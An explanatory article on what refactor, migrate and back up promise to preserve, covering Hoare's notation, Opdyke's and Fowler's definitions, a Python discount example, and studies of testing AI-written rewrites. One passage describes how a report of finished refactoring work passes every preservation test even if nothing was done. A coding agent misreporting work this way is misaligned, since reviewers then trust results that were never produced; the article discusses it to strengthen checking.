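# Software verbs that promise to preserve something: refactor, migrate and back up

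## What it means for a verb to carry a checkable promise

Refactor, migrate and back up describe work on existing software, and each carries a promise that something will stay as it was. To refactor is to restructure code without changing what it does. To migrate is to move a system or its data somewhere new without losing anything. To back up is to make a copy from which people can restore the original. Programmers also improve, update and clean up software, but those verbs carry no such promise, or only a vague one.

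If a plan says to "refactor the billing module", the self-contained part of a company's software that works out what each customer owes, it rules out any change in the module's results. "Improve the billing module" would rule out very little, since almost any result is better by some measure. Suppose an order came to €120.00 before the work and the same order comes to €119.99 after it. If the step was to refactor, the missing cent is a failure even if it comes from a better rounding rule, and anyone can find it by comparing the two invoices. If the step was to improve, nobody can tell from the wording whether something has gone wrong, because the programmer may have adopted a better rounding rule.

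Under the strict definition, a refactoring must preserve even faulty behavior. If a module charges the wrong tax rate, refactoring it leaves the wrong rate in place, and correcting the rate is separate work under a separate verb. Some projects label the two kinds of work separately in their records. libpointmatcher's *Conventional Commits specification quick reference*, a guide for contributors to an open-source library, defines refactor as "A code change that neither fixes a bug nor adds a feature", and has other labels for fixes, features and speed improvements. Read literally, that definition would also cover a change that introduces a new bug. Programmers disagree about how strictly to use the word, but only the strict sense gives a reviewer something to check.

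### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The vocabulary for promises about programs is older than any of these labels. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), C. A. R. Hoare wrote such a promise as P {Q} R, which means that if statement P is true before program Q starts, statement R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and programmers now call R the postcondition.

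Hoare's worked example is a program that divides by repeated subtraction. To divide 17 by 5, it starts with a remainder of 17 and a quotient of 0. As long as the remainder is at least 5, it subtracts 5 from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient. The remainder and quotient go from 17 and 0 to 12 and 1, then 7 and 2, then 2 and 3, where the program stops. The postcondition is that the remainder plus 5 times the quotient equals 17, and that the remainder is smaller than 5. The first part is true at the end because it was true all along, even as both numbers changed (17 + 0, 12 + 5, 7 + 10 and 2 + 15 all equal 17). A property that holds both before and after an action is an invariant.

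This example needs no precondition because a statement in Hoare's notation applies only if the program finishes. If the divisor is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes. Guaranteeing an answer requires the precondition that the divisor is not 0.

To use Hoare's method on the billing module, someone would have to write down what a correct invoice is, including every discount, tax rule and rounding convention. A promise to preserve behaviour makes this unnecessary, because the old version serves as the standard. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems migrate whole programs, takes its right answers from the original system and so needs no separate specification. The invariant in a refactoring therefore links two versions of a program, whereas Hoare's links successive moments in one run. Using the old version as the standard also means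 that the planner doesn't have to list everything the work must leave alone. Such a list has no natural end, a difficulty that artificial intelligence researchers call the frame problem.

### What to compare

Every edit changes the text of the code, and it may also make the program run a few milliseconds slower. A promise of sameness therefore needs to specify what people will compare before and after. The observable interface, or O, is the set of outputs, files, responses or stored data that they compare. For the billing module, O might consist of the invoices, the amounts in the company's ledger and the module's replies to other programs. Hong and colleagues give other examples, including the files an installation puts on a disk and the responses of a web service.

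Anything outside O can change. A company that cares about speed has to include running time in O, with some tolerance, because no two runs take exactly the same time. If O is too narrow, covering only the totals on the invoices, for example, the due dates could vanish without anyone noticing. O can also be too wide. If it includes the time of printing, even two runs of the old version will differ. Comparing two runs of the old version before the work starts is an easy way to find that mistake.

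With O settled, a verb's promise has two parts. The change condition is the part of its meaning that states what must become different. The preservation condition is the part that states what must stay the same:

O(after) = O(before)

Hong and colleagues define code migration using a formal version of this pair. The table applies it to four verbs that carry the promise, with "fix" and "improve" for contrast.

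| Verb | Change condition | Preservation condition | Typical O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactor | The code has a different structure | O(after) = O(before) | The program's outputs, files and responses |
| Migrate code | A new language, framework or platform has replaced the old one | O(after) = O(before) | The program's outputs, files and responses |
| Migrate data | The data are in the new store | O(after) = O(before) | Every record, and the answers to the same queries |
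| Back up | A separate copy exists | O(system rebuilt from the copy) = O(system when copied) | The stored data, sometimes the whole working system |
| Fix | A particular fault is gone | O(after) = O(before), except where the fault showed | The program's outputs, files and responses |
| Improve | Something is better, by no stated measure | None | None |

In the second row, a framework is a ready-made code structure on which programmers build an application, and a platform is the operating system or other environment in which the application runs.

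The rows differ in how much they specify. "Refactor" sets a strict requirement for what must stay the same but a loose one for what must change, so moving one line to another file might count as a new structure. A planner can tighten it by naming the change, as in "refactor the billing module so that one function holds all the tax rules". For "migrate data", O has to compare what the records mean rather than the characters on the disk, because the new store may write the same date in another notation. For "back up", the "after" is a system that may not exist yet, so somebody has to rebuild it from the copy before there is anything to compare.

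"Fix" is a middle case. If invoices in Japanese yen come out wrong, a fix should change the yen invoices and leave those in euros alone. The verb does promise to preserve something, but with an exception, and a reviewer can check the promise only if the plan states what the exception covers. "Fix the currency bug" doesn't state which invoices should change.

A preservation condition is also easier to disprove than to prove. One differing invoice proves that the programmer broke the promise, but a thousand matching invoices don't prove that the programmer kept it, since the invoice for the next order may differ. Hoare wrote in 1969 that programmers usually try a reasonably wide variety of cases, see them work, and come to believe that the program always will.

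### Renaming a function

A function is a named piece of code that other code runs by calling its name. Suppose a company's billing module has a function called `total`, which takes an order and returns the amount due. Two other parts of the company's program, the invoice printer and the monthly report, call it. A programmer finds the name unclear and wants to change it to `amount_due`. The change condition is that the function has the new name and the old name is gone from the company's code.

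If the programmer edits only the function, the invoice printer still calls the old name, which no longer exists, and no invoice comes out. Martin Fowler, whose 1999 book *Refactoring* is a standard work, says in *Is Changing Interfaces Refactoring* (2007) that a change of name is a refactoring provided that the programmer changes all the callers too. When the programmer also edits the printer and the report, the invoices and reports come out exactly as before, so the promise holds.

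Suppose the company's accountant also has a small script, on a computer the programmer cannot reach, that calls `total` every night. If O consists of the invoices and the reports, the renaming is still a refactoring. If O also includes the replies to outside callers, it is not, because the script received 120.00 last night and receives an error message tonight. Whether the same edit counts as a refactoring therefore depends on who must see the same behavior.

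Fowler calls an interface that code elsewhere relies on in this way a published interface. *Published Interface* (2003) distinguishes calls from inside the code base, which a programmer can update after renaming something, from calls from outside it, which need more complicated treatment. Fowler counts a published interface as part of the system's observable behaviour, so on that view the accountant's script belongs to O and the renaming broke the promise. This is the safer view for a planner because, with enough users, somebody will depend on nearly everything a system visibly does, whether or not its makers promised it.

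The programmer could keep `total` as a second name that passes every call on to `amount_due`. The accountant's script would then work again, but the change condition would need rewording, since the old name now survives on purpose. O would be better defined as the replies to every call that worked before, because the accountant cares about those replies and they would not change. If O included the exact list of available names, it would change, since there would be two names instead of one.

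Even inside the company's own code, it can be hard to find all the callers of a function. Fowler warns that some programs store a function's name as text or assemble it while running. A search for `total` will not find a caller that builds the name by joining "to" and "tal", so Fowler wants tests even when a tool does the renaming automatically.

### Why doing nothing passes half the check

Suppose the programmer reports the renaming as finished but has done nothing. The invoices and reports match, and the accountant's script runs as it did yesterday. O(after) equals O(before) because "after" and "before" are the same program. Hong and colleagues point out that more tests do not help, because each test takes its expected answer from the original program, which therefore passes them all.

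A bug fix should make at least one failing test pass, so if nobody does the work, that test still fails. With refactoring and migration, every test can pass both before and after, so the results can be the same whether the work was done perfectly or never started. The change condition therefore needs its own check, which is often simple, such as searching the code for the old name, looking for files in the old language, or checking which database holds the records.

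The second check is not enough on its own either. A programmer could replace `total` with `amount_due` everywhere and also delete the line that adds tax. The search for the old name would find nothing, but every invoice would be wrong.

Backups fit the pattern, except that looking only at the live system won't reveal a missed backup. A backup job that never ran leaves the live data unchanged, so people discover the omission when they try to rebuild the system from the copy alone.

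### Coding agents, plans and pull requests

Coding agents now do much of the work these verbs describe. They are AI systems that read a project's repository (its store of code and past changes), edit it and run commands on their own. Many can write a plan first. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine. The agent inspects the code and drafts a text file of intended steps, and a developer reads, edits or approves the file before the work begins. A plan step is one instruction in that file, like the two about the billing module.

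Abubakar and colleagues searched 36,710 software projects for saved plans and found 85, in ten projects. The largest group, with 20 plans, covered refactoring and migration, and 40 of the 85 plans had a section on testing or validation. These figures mostly describe one team's habits, since 66 of the plans came from a single Salesforce project. Three of the other 19 concerned refactoring or migration.

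Some plans already contain both conditions without naming them. Abubakar and colleagues quote one that moves a project's automatic tests to another service and requires proof that the new set-up works before anyone retires the old one. *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025), OpenAI's guide to replacing old business software with the help of its coding agent, goes further. It has the agent write a separate validation document that explains how to run the old and new systems on the same data and states O by defining what "matching outputs" means in practice.

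When the work is done, the agent usually submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a description, which someone reviews before the changes join the project. Kyle Daigle, chief operating officer of the code-hosting site GitHub, told the podcast AI & I that agents created 17 million pull requests on the site in March 2026. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) give a rate of more than 17 million a month for June and report that practitioners' most common complaint was that reviewers could not keep up.

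A reviewer who opens a pull request labelled "refactor billing module" sees the old and new code side by side. This comparison is direct evidence about the change condition. It doesn't show the invoices the module produces, so to judge the preservation condition, the reviewer has to reason from the code, look for test results, or trust the label.

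## What refactor promises, and what people mean by it

Programmers used the word "refactoring" before anyone had defined it. Brian Foote joined Ralph Johnson's research group at the University of Illinois in the late 1980s. In *Refactoring's Original Sin* (2011), Foote recalls that when members of the group had made working code clearer, they called the new version better factored. They were borrowing from arithmetic, where 12 is still 12 when written as 3 × 4. Often they didn't change what the code did at all, though the tidying usually prepared for some later improvement in function.

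William Opdyke, one of Johnson's doctoral students, gave the word a narrower meaning in *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (1992). For Opdyke, a refactoring is a specific kind of edit, such as renaming a function, that comes with a list of preconditions. If they are true before the edit, the program will behave the same after it, meaning that the whole program will produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Opdyke pictures a circle around the affected code. Anything inside it may change, as long as the results look the same from outside.

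Opdyke shows that preconditions are needed because a program can still compile after an edit changes what it does. The compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, only rejects code that breaks the language's rules. In many languages, programmers group functions into classes, and one class can inherit functions from another. In Opdyke's example, a parent class has a function F1, and a child class has functions F2 and F3, where F3 calls the inherited F1. If a programmer renames F2 to F1, the program still compiles, but F3 now calls the renamed function instead of the inherited one, so it probably does something different. The preconditions for renaming a function therefore include a check for inherited functions with the same name.

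Opdyke defined 26 small refactorings and used them to build three large ones. A sequence of steps preserves behavior if every step does, so little separate argument was needed to show that the large refactorings preserve it. A few of the refactorings' preconditions are undecidable, meaning no procedure can settle them for every program, so a cautious tool has to reject an edit when it cannot determine whether it is safe.

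This definition doesn't require the code to improve, and Opdyke warns that arbitrary refactorings are more likely to spoil a program's design than to improve it. Fowler, whose book *Refactoring* (1999) took its definitions from the work of Johnson's group, made improvement part of the meaning. He defines a refactoring as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". To refactor is to restructure software through a series of such changes, perhaps a couple of dozen in a few hours. Rewriting code only to make it faster is not refactoring, even if the results stay the same, because the purpose is different.

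Fowler also relied on testing. Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2012) point out in *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits* that the 72 kinds of change in his catalog do not necessarily preserve behavior, which is why he tells programmers to write tests first. The programmer then runs the tests after each small change. In *Refactoring Malapropism* (2004), Fowler adds that refactoring should not leave a system broken for more than a few minutes at a time. On this view, people who say their system will be down for two days while they refactor it are doing some other kind of restructuring.

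### Extract Method, step by step

One entry in Fowler's catalog is Extract Method, which turns part of a long function into a function of its own. (A method is a function that belongs to a class.) Opdyke had described the same edit in 1992 under the name "convert code segment to function". Here is a small version of the billing module's `amount_due`, written in the language Python:

```python
def amount_due(order):
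    amount = order.price
    if order.member:
        amount = amount - 10
    return amount * 1.20
```

Members get €10 off, and everyone pays 20% tax. A member who orders goods priced at €110 owes €120.00.

Suppose a programmer wants to move the two discount lines, the ones that start with `if`, into their own function. Opdyke's preconditions concern the ties between the chosen lines and the rest of the function:

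- The chosen lines must not define a local variable (one that exists only inside the function) that code outside them uses.
- They must not jump to another part of the function.
- No other part of the function may jump into the middle of them.

The discount lines meet all three. The programmer then creates the new function, under a name that nothing else uses, and passes it the variables it needs. Nothing calls the new function yet, so the program still behaves as before. Finally, the programmer replaces the old lines with a call to the new function. The precondition for this step is that the function does exactly what those lines did. Opdyke therefore lets the function work on a copy of any variable that the lines only read, but requires any change to a variable to reach the original function.

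In this attempt, the programmer has missed that last point:

```python
def apply_discount(order, amount):
    if order.member:
        amount = amount - 10

def amount_due(order):
    amount = order.price
    apply_discount(order, amount)
    return amount * 1.20
```

The new function subtracts €10 from its own `amount` but doesn't return the result, so the `amount` in the original function is still 110. The member now owes €132.00. Python reports no error, and customers who are not members get the same invoices as before, so a test that used only their orders would pass. To fix this, the programmer has to add `return amount` as the last line of `apply_discount` and change the call to `amount = apply_discount(order, amount)`.

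Jumps can cause similar trouble. Suppose the chosen lines included an instruction to return 0 for a cancelled order. Once moved, that instruction would end only the new function, and the original function would carry on and bill the customer.

Many programming editors have a tool that checks such conditions and does the extraction automatically, but programmers often work by hand. Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black, in *How We Refactor, and How We Know It* (2009), examined 40 saved changes to Eclipse, a widely used programming editor, and to a related testing tool. They found ten uses of Extract Method. The programmers had done nine of these by hand, even though they maintained Eclipse's refactoring tools. The Microsoft engineers in the study by Kim and colleagues estimated that they did 86% of their refactoring by hand. Programmers who work this way have to notice a missed precondition themselves,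 or rely on a test that happens to include a member's order.

### What counts as behavior

The wrong invoice is a clear failure because any sensible observable interface (O) includes the amount due. Other effects are harder to classify, and the table gives an example of each from the billing module. An exception is an error signal that interrupts a program's normal course, and reflection lets a program examine its own code while it runs.

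| Kind of behavior | Possible change | Who or what might be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Return values | An order comes to €119.99 instead of €120.00 | Every caller, and the customer |
| Exceptions | An order with no price comes to €0 instead of causing an error | A caller that catches the error and asks for the price |
| Timing | The monthly invoices take three hours instead of one | A job that starts two hours later and needs them |
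| Memory use | The module loads all orders at once instead of one by one | A small server that runs out of memory |
| Log text | "Payment failed" becomes "Payment declined" | A monitoring program that searches the log for "failed" |
| Reflection | A function has a new name | Code that looks functions up by name |
| Undocumented quirks | Invoices no longer come out in alphabetical order | A script that relies on the order |

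If O included everything in the table, hardly any edit would qualify as a refactoring. Even Extract Method adds a function, so a program that prints a list of its own functions would print a longer list afterwards. Opdyke ran into the same problem with memory, because adding a variable to a class makes every object of that class larger, and a program that measures its own objects could then behave differently. He excluded programs that depend on the size or physical layout of their objects, arguing that most object-oriented programs don't and that doing so is bad style.

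Definitions of refactoring are less exact about speed. Fowler writes in *Refactoring* that optimizing a component usually doesn't change its behavior "(other than its speed)", which counts speed as behavior but makes an exception for it. He also says that no user, including another programmer, can tell that a refactoring has happened, but a user who has to wait three hours for invoices can tell. Some programmers refactor to make code faster. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 12% named better performance as a benefit they had seen from refactoring, and 8% said that slow code was a reason to start.

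A blog essay, *What is Refactoring*, traces much of the confusion about the word to the phrase "observable behavior". Another, *Refactoring: strong vs weak* (2025), finds two meanings in wide use. In the strong sense, the programmer changes how the code is expressed but not how it works. In the weak sense, the code may work differently as long as it fulfills the same requirements. A standard that requires O to stay the same falls between the two. For example, if a programmer replaces the method that sorts invoices with a faster one, the code works differently, so this is not refactoring in the strong sense. If the invoices come out in the same order, O is unchanged. If two customers called Smith swap places and no requirement covers their order, the change is still refactoring in the weak sense, but O has changed if it includes the exact order of the invoices.

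So choosing O requires knowing who uses the program. Return values and exceptions nearly always belong in O, because callers act on them directly. A programmer has to find out whether anything depends on log text or the order of a list. Memory use, like running time, only has to stay within a tolerance.

### When the behavior is a bug

Refactoring tends to expose bugs. Fowler writes in *Refactoring* that reworking code until its assumptions are clear makes some bugs impossible to miss. The programmer must then choose between fixing those bugs and keeping the refactoring strict, since a strict refactoring has to preserve them.

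Fowler's book has a practical answer, which it credits to the programmer Kent Beck. A programmer wears one of two hats at a time, one for adding function and one for refactoring, and may swap them several times in ten minutes. Beck's image concerns new features, but the same routine works for a bug. The programmer can finish refactoring with the bug in place, check that the program's behavior hasn't changed, and then fix the bug separately, or fix the bug first and then refactor the corrected code.

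Keeping the steps apart makes the check much simpler. If the programmer only refactors, any difference between the old and new invoices is an error. If the programmer also corrects the tax rate, thousands of invoices may differ, and someone has to work out which differ only because of the tax. They could easily overlook an invoice that is also missing a member's discount.

It is also not always obvious whether a behavior is a bug. Michael Feathers's *Changing Software* (2004) describes a manager who wants the company logo moved from the left side of a web page to the right. The manager may see this as fixing a problem, while the programmers may see it as a new feature. Similarly, a programmer might think the billing module is wrong to round every amount down to the cent, when the company promised this to a large customer years ago. If the programmer leaves the rounding alone and reports it,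 someone who knows about the promise has a chance to object to changing it.

The strict rule can't be applied when code has no settled behavior to preserve, such as a module that gives a different answer each time it reads a damaged order. Fowler remarks in *Refactoring Malapropism* that it is hard to see how anyone could refactor something whose behavior is not well defined. The programmer would first have to decide what the module should do with damaged orders, and that would change its function.

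### Refactoring alone and mixed into other work

Beck's metaphor of two hats separates refactoring from adding features, but programmers often record both in the same commit. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call it floss refactoring when a programmer tidies code a little at a time while adding a feature or fixing a bug. They call it root-canal refactoring when the programmer sets other work aside for a longer period to restructure code that has deteriorated.

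To find out which is more common, two of the researchers compared old and new code by hand for the 40 changes to Eclipse and its companion tool. Each change was a commit, a set of edits that a programmer saves to the project's history with a short message. Half of the messages contained words that suggest refactoring, such as "move" or "rename", but the researchers did not know which commits these belonged to. Among the 20 commits with such words, they found six that contained only refactoring, five that mixed it with changes in behavior, eight that changed behavior without any refactoring, and one that changed only comments or spacing. Among the 20 without such words, six were mixed and none contained only refactoring.

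Only about a tenth of the project's commits had messages with these words, so the researchers weighted the two groups accordingly. They estimated that 30% of commits mixed refactoring with other changes and that 3% contained refactoring alone. About 98% of individual refactorings were in mixed commits. The 3% figure rests on just six commits from a handful of expert programmers, so it could be well off, but the gap between 3% and 30% is wide. Fowler's textbook also recommends mixing. It advises against setting time aside for refactoring and suggests doing it in short bursts whenever it helps with something else.

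A submission that mixes refactoring with a bug fix or new feature is a tangled change. Every refactoring step in it may have preserved behavior, but the reviewer usually sees only the code before and after all the work. Because the fix or feature was supposed to change behavior, comparing O(before) with O(after) can't show whether the refactoring preserved it. A programmer can avoid this problem and still refactor in short bursts by saving a separate commit at each switch between refactoring and changing behavior.

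A commit message is also weak evidence of refactoring. Nine of the 20 commits with refactoring words in their messages contained no refactoring. Some of these mismatches arose because programmers had copied in the title of a bug report that happened to include one of the words. "Move" and "rename" are also weaker clues than "refactor" would be.

### What programmers mean by the word

Kim and colleagues wrote to 1,290 engineers at Microsoft who had used some form of the word "refactor" to describe their own changes in the previous two years, and 328 replied. One question was "how do you define refactoring?" The researchers sorted the answers by topic and found that 78% described an improvement, for example in readability, ease of maintenance or performance, and that 46% did not mention preserving behavior, semantics or functionality. One engineer defined refactoring as "Rewriting code to make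 it better in some way."

This result could mean that the promise is part of the word's meaning only because some writers defined it that way. Opdyke needed a precise meaning for research on automatic tools, and Fowler adopted it, remarking that "when you write a book you get to choose your own definitions". Foote, who watched Opdyke define the term, writes in *Refactoring's Original Sin* that the narrow meaning pushed aside a broader, more casual one. By 2004 Fowler was complaining in *Refactoring Malapropism* about people who used the word for any restructuring, and conceded that "I may be fighting a losing game here". If so, someone who writes "refactor" in a plan has promised nothing unless the readers use Fowler's definition.

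The other reading is that programmers share a core meaning and use the word loosely. Foote's account partly supports this, since even the casual use in the 1980s often meant reworking code without changing how it worked. The survey question also doesn't show whether people reject a condition or just didn't think to mention it. Someone who defines repainting a house as making it look nicer isn't denying that the walls stay where they are. Another engineer in the survey kept the strict meaning while describing tangled changes, writing that "strictly speaking" behavior does not change, but that in reality people usually refactor while adding features or fixing bugs.

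The survey's answers about risk are stronger evidence on this point. When Kim and colleagues asked what could go wrong, 77% of participants named subtle bugs and regressions, which are failures in something that used to work. If that 77% and the 46% who left preservation out of their definition come from the same group of respondents, at least 23% of the group must be in both, because the two figures add up to 123%. So at least half of the people who left preservation out still regarded broken behavior as a danger of refactoring.

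This supports the idea that programmers share a core meaning of "refactor", but a weaker one than Fowler's. Most of these programmers seem to agree that nothing should break, whereas Opdyke and Fowler require that nothing observable should change. An engineer can worry about breaking things and still be happy to correct a wrong tax rate along the way. Both rules exclude an edit that loses the member's discount, but only the weaker rule allows one that corrects the tax rate. The survey did not test this difference directly by showing programmers both edits and asking which count as refactoring. It also covered only one company, where three quarters of the engineers who received it did not reply.

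The stricter rule therefore seems to be partly a stipulation. It is easier to check, but a reviewer can hold a programmer to it only if both know that "refactor" was meant strictly.

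## Checking preserved behaviour by running both versions

A programmer and a reviewer who agree to use "refactor" strictly still have to find out whether the new code behaves like the old. The most direct way is to run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Programmers commonly do this in four ways, which differ in where the inputs and expected answers come from. In rough order of strength, they run the project's existing tests, record new tests from the old version's output, run both versions side by side on a large set of data, or generate the inputs with a program.

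### The existing test suite

An automated test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer somebody wrote beforehand. A test for the billing module might order goods priced at €110 for a member and check that the amount due is €120.00. A project's collection of tests is its test suite. If every test passes before a refactoring and one fails afterwards, the refactoring has probably changed the code's behaviour. The check takes little effort, because the tests already exist and a programmer or coding agent can run them after every edit.

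A test suite covers only the cases somebody thought of, so one without a member's order would miss the lost discount. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case from an Apache open-source project. A function named `getTokenList` originally copied some words into a new list and returned it. A programmer shortened the function to return a view of the original words instead. The view has the same contents as the copy, so a test that compares them passes, but code that tries to add a word to the returned list now crashes. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) advises treating a passing suite as evidence about the tested behavior only.

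Refactoring can also stop a test from running at all. If a programmer renames `total` to `amount_due`, a test that calls `total` fails even though the program still produces the same invoices. This happened often in the experiment reported in *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), in which AI models repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. After the researchers reviewed the failures and corrected a handful of tests, 58,419 of 59,489 passed. Even the original code failed some tests, apparently because the researchers' computers handled details such as line breaks differently. If they hadn't run the tests on the original code first, they might have blamed the models for those failures.

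Updating the tests to match the new names solves the problem but weakens the evidence, since a mistaken update could hide a change in behavior. The alternative is to test through code that the refactoring did not change, which for the renamed function could be the invoice printer. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) uses 41 known refactoring bugs, each with one test that runs unchanged on both versions and gives different results. Ayub and colleagues automated the approach by using an AI model to write extra calling code and tests that work with both versions. On 183 refactoring commits, their tool was right about whether behavior had changed in about 76% of cases. Every change it reported was real, which suggests that its mistakes were changes the tests missed.

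### Tests recorded from the old version

When code has few tests, a programmer can create some by recording what the code currently does. Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, calls these characterization tests and shows how to write one for an obscure function that seems to strip formatting tags from text. The programmer passes it the words "plain text" and deliberately enters an empty value as the expected answer. The test fails, and the error message shows that the function returned "plain text". The programmer pastes that in as the expected answer. The test now passes, and it will fail if an edit changes this output.

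Such a test records faults along with all other behaviour, as a strict refactoring requires. Feathers recalls fixing a bug early on and then hearing complaints from users who had relied on the bug. He argues that a system in use becomes, in a way, its own specification.

A recorded test may also pass because it checks nothing useful. Mark Seemann's *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) recommends breaking the code on purpose, confirming that the test fails for the expected reason, and then undoing the change. Mutation testing automates this by making many small changes to the code, one at a time, and checking whether any test fails.

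Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, needed that safeguard when they used AI models to refactor a commercial web application of about 19,000 lines. The models first wrote 382 tests that captured existing behavior. They then restructured the code but were not allowed to edit the test files, except in rare cases such as a renamed variable. When the models worked unsupervised, nearly 40% of the tests ran code without checking it effectively, so the researchers used mutation testing to find those tests. In the modules with the most logic, the finished suite exercised 78% of the branches, the alternative paths that an instruction such as `if` creates. A change on one of the other branches could have gone unnoticed.

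A test that records a bug as expected behavior will fail when somebody fixes the bug. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, put faults into 145 past pull requests from three open-source Python projects and had an AI model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behavior, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Whoever fixes such a fault needs to know that a failing test may only record the old behavior.

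Most of the remaining tests gave the same result on the faulty and the correct code. That is a problem for refactoring too, because such tests would not detect the fault if an edit introduced it. The trial was hard, however, because Charoosaei and colleagues had kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed.

### Differential testing

A recorded test stores the expected output for one input. If the old version still runs, it can supply the output for any input. Differential testing means running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. McKeeman developed the method for compilers in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) by giving several of them the same generated programs and looking for disagreements. The method uses computer time in place of the slow human work of deciding what each output should be. When several compilers disagree, someone still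 has to work out which is wrong, but in a refactoring the old version is the standard by definition.

*Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) reports a survey of 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams were using differential tests. A typical test runs both versions on the same input data, often a sample from the live system, and uses a tool to list the differences between their outputs. About two thirds of the engineers used between 1,000 and 1 million records. Some saved the old version's output to avoid running it again, which turns the differential test into a very large recorded test.

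The engineers valued these tests for catching effects that nobody had thought to look for, especially in parts of a system that belonged to other teams, but they kept their ordinary tests too. A differential test typically took 30 minutes to an hour, and slowness was the most common complaint. Live data also contains only what customers have already done, so if nobody has yet ordered on 29 February, no sample will include such an order.

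### Fuzzing

A fuzzer is a program that generates test inputs, often thousands of them. Purely random characters make poor inputs because most programs reject them at once. McKeeman found that they rarely got past a compiler's first stage, and so worked up through seven levels of input quality, ending with generated programs that resembled real ones.

The generator therefore has to produce valid inputs. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), which describes a testing tool, gives the example of binary search, a fast way to find a number in a sorted list. The generator for this example makes a sorted list of different numbers and picks a target that is sometimes in the list and sometimes not. A generator for the billing module could pick a price at random and make half the customers members. With the faulty discount function, the first member's order would expose the error, because the old version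 would charge €12 less than the new one.

Many fuzzers are coverage-guided. They track which parts of the code each input reaches and vary the inputs that reach new code. This helps them find branches that random inputs would rarely reach.

### How often AI rewrites changed the results

In February 2026 the same researchers, Dristi and Dwyer, used fuzzing to check code that AI models had rewritten (*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*). They took 364 small Python programs from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, and asked six models to rewrite each program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler. This gave 4,368 rewrites, of which 3,538 remained after they removed those that didn't compile or took too long to run.

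Dristi and Dwyer generated 2,000 inputs for each single function, the kind of code in HumanEval and MBPP, and 1,000 for each complete program, the kind in APPS. They ran the original and the rewrite on every input and applied this definition:

Eq(C, C′) = 1 if C(i) = C′(i) for every input i in I; otherwise Eq(C, C′) = 0

C is the original code, C′ is the rewrite and I is the set of generated inputs. A single mismatch makes the score 0. Full functional equivalence requires the same result on every permitted input, so a score of 1 means only that the fuzzer found no difference.

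GPT-4o did best, with 19% of its rewrites not equivalent to the original. The rate was 22% for Olmo-3 and Qwen-2.5, 26% for CodeLlama, 34% for StarChat2 and 35% for Codestral. About 26% of rewrites were not equivalent whether the goal was to simplify the code or to speed it up. The table gives the results by collection.

| Collection | Existing tests per program | Rewrites analyzed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent, but passed all existing tests |
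|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 (20.7% of 333) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 (21.6% of 194) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 (22.4% of 406) |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 (21.7% of 933) |

One of the APPS figures must be wrong, since 100 programs, six models and two prompts allow at most 1,200 rewrites. The error is too small to affect the main pattern.

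The existing tests caught most of the changed programs but missed more than a fifth. APPS has by far the most tests per program, yet its tests missed a slightly larger share than the others. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests follow the same paths through the code. For a reviewer, it is more useful to know that at least 7% of the rewrites that passed the existing tests had changed behavior. The fuzzer found no mismatch in 2,605 rewrites, so at most 2,807 can have passed those tests (2,605 plus the 202 in the last column).

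These rates don't describe the coding agents of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other five models are fairly small, with 13 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote its answer in one go, whereas a coding agent can run tests and correct its mistakes. But the programs were small and self-contained, and real projects are usually harder to change safely. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes, but if those mistakes are subtler, the existing tests might miss a larger share of them.

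The prompts asked the models to "optimize" or "simplify" code, not "refactor" it, so the study can't show whether the word "refactor" would have made the models more careful. Neither prompt explicitly told the model to keep the program's output the same, though both told it to return the original code if it could not make the change "safely". Half of the rewrites were meant only to make code faster, so they were not refactorings by Fowler's definition. The study also counted returning the original code unchanged as a success, so the failure rate among programs that the models changed may be higher.

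### What a clean run shows

If the two versions give different results for even one permitted input, they are not equivalent. Matching results prove equivalence only if the tests cover every permitted input. That is feasible for a function whose only input is a month of the year, but not for one that accepts any text. In a remark that Seemann traces to a 1969 conference in Rome, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Showing that two versions match on an unlimited range of inputs requires a mathematical proof.

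The trials of DIFUZZI include some false reassurance of this kind. Dristi and Dwyer ran the tool, which tries 1,000 inputs by default, on pairs of programs that gave different results on existing tests. It found a difference in every pair where one program was a copy of the other with a single small edit. When the two programs were separate solutions to the same problem, it found a difference in 92% of pairs. It missed the difference in the other 8%, which is a good reason to use both the fuzzer and existing tests.

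A clean run can still put a limit on how common mismatches are. Suppose the two versions disagree on a fraction p of all the inputs that a generator might produce. If the generator draws each input independently, the chance that 2,000 inputs in a row all match is (1 − p)^2000. The largest p that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time comes from this equation:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05

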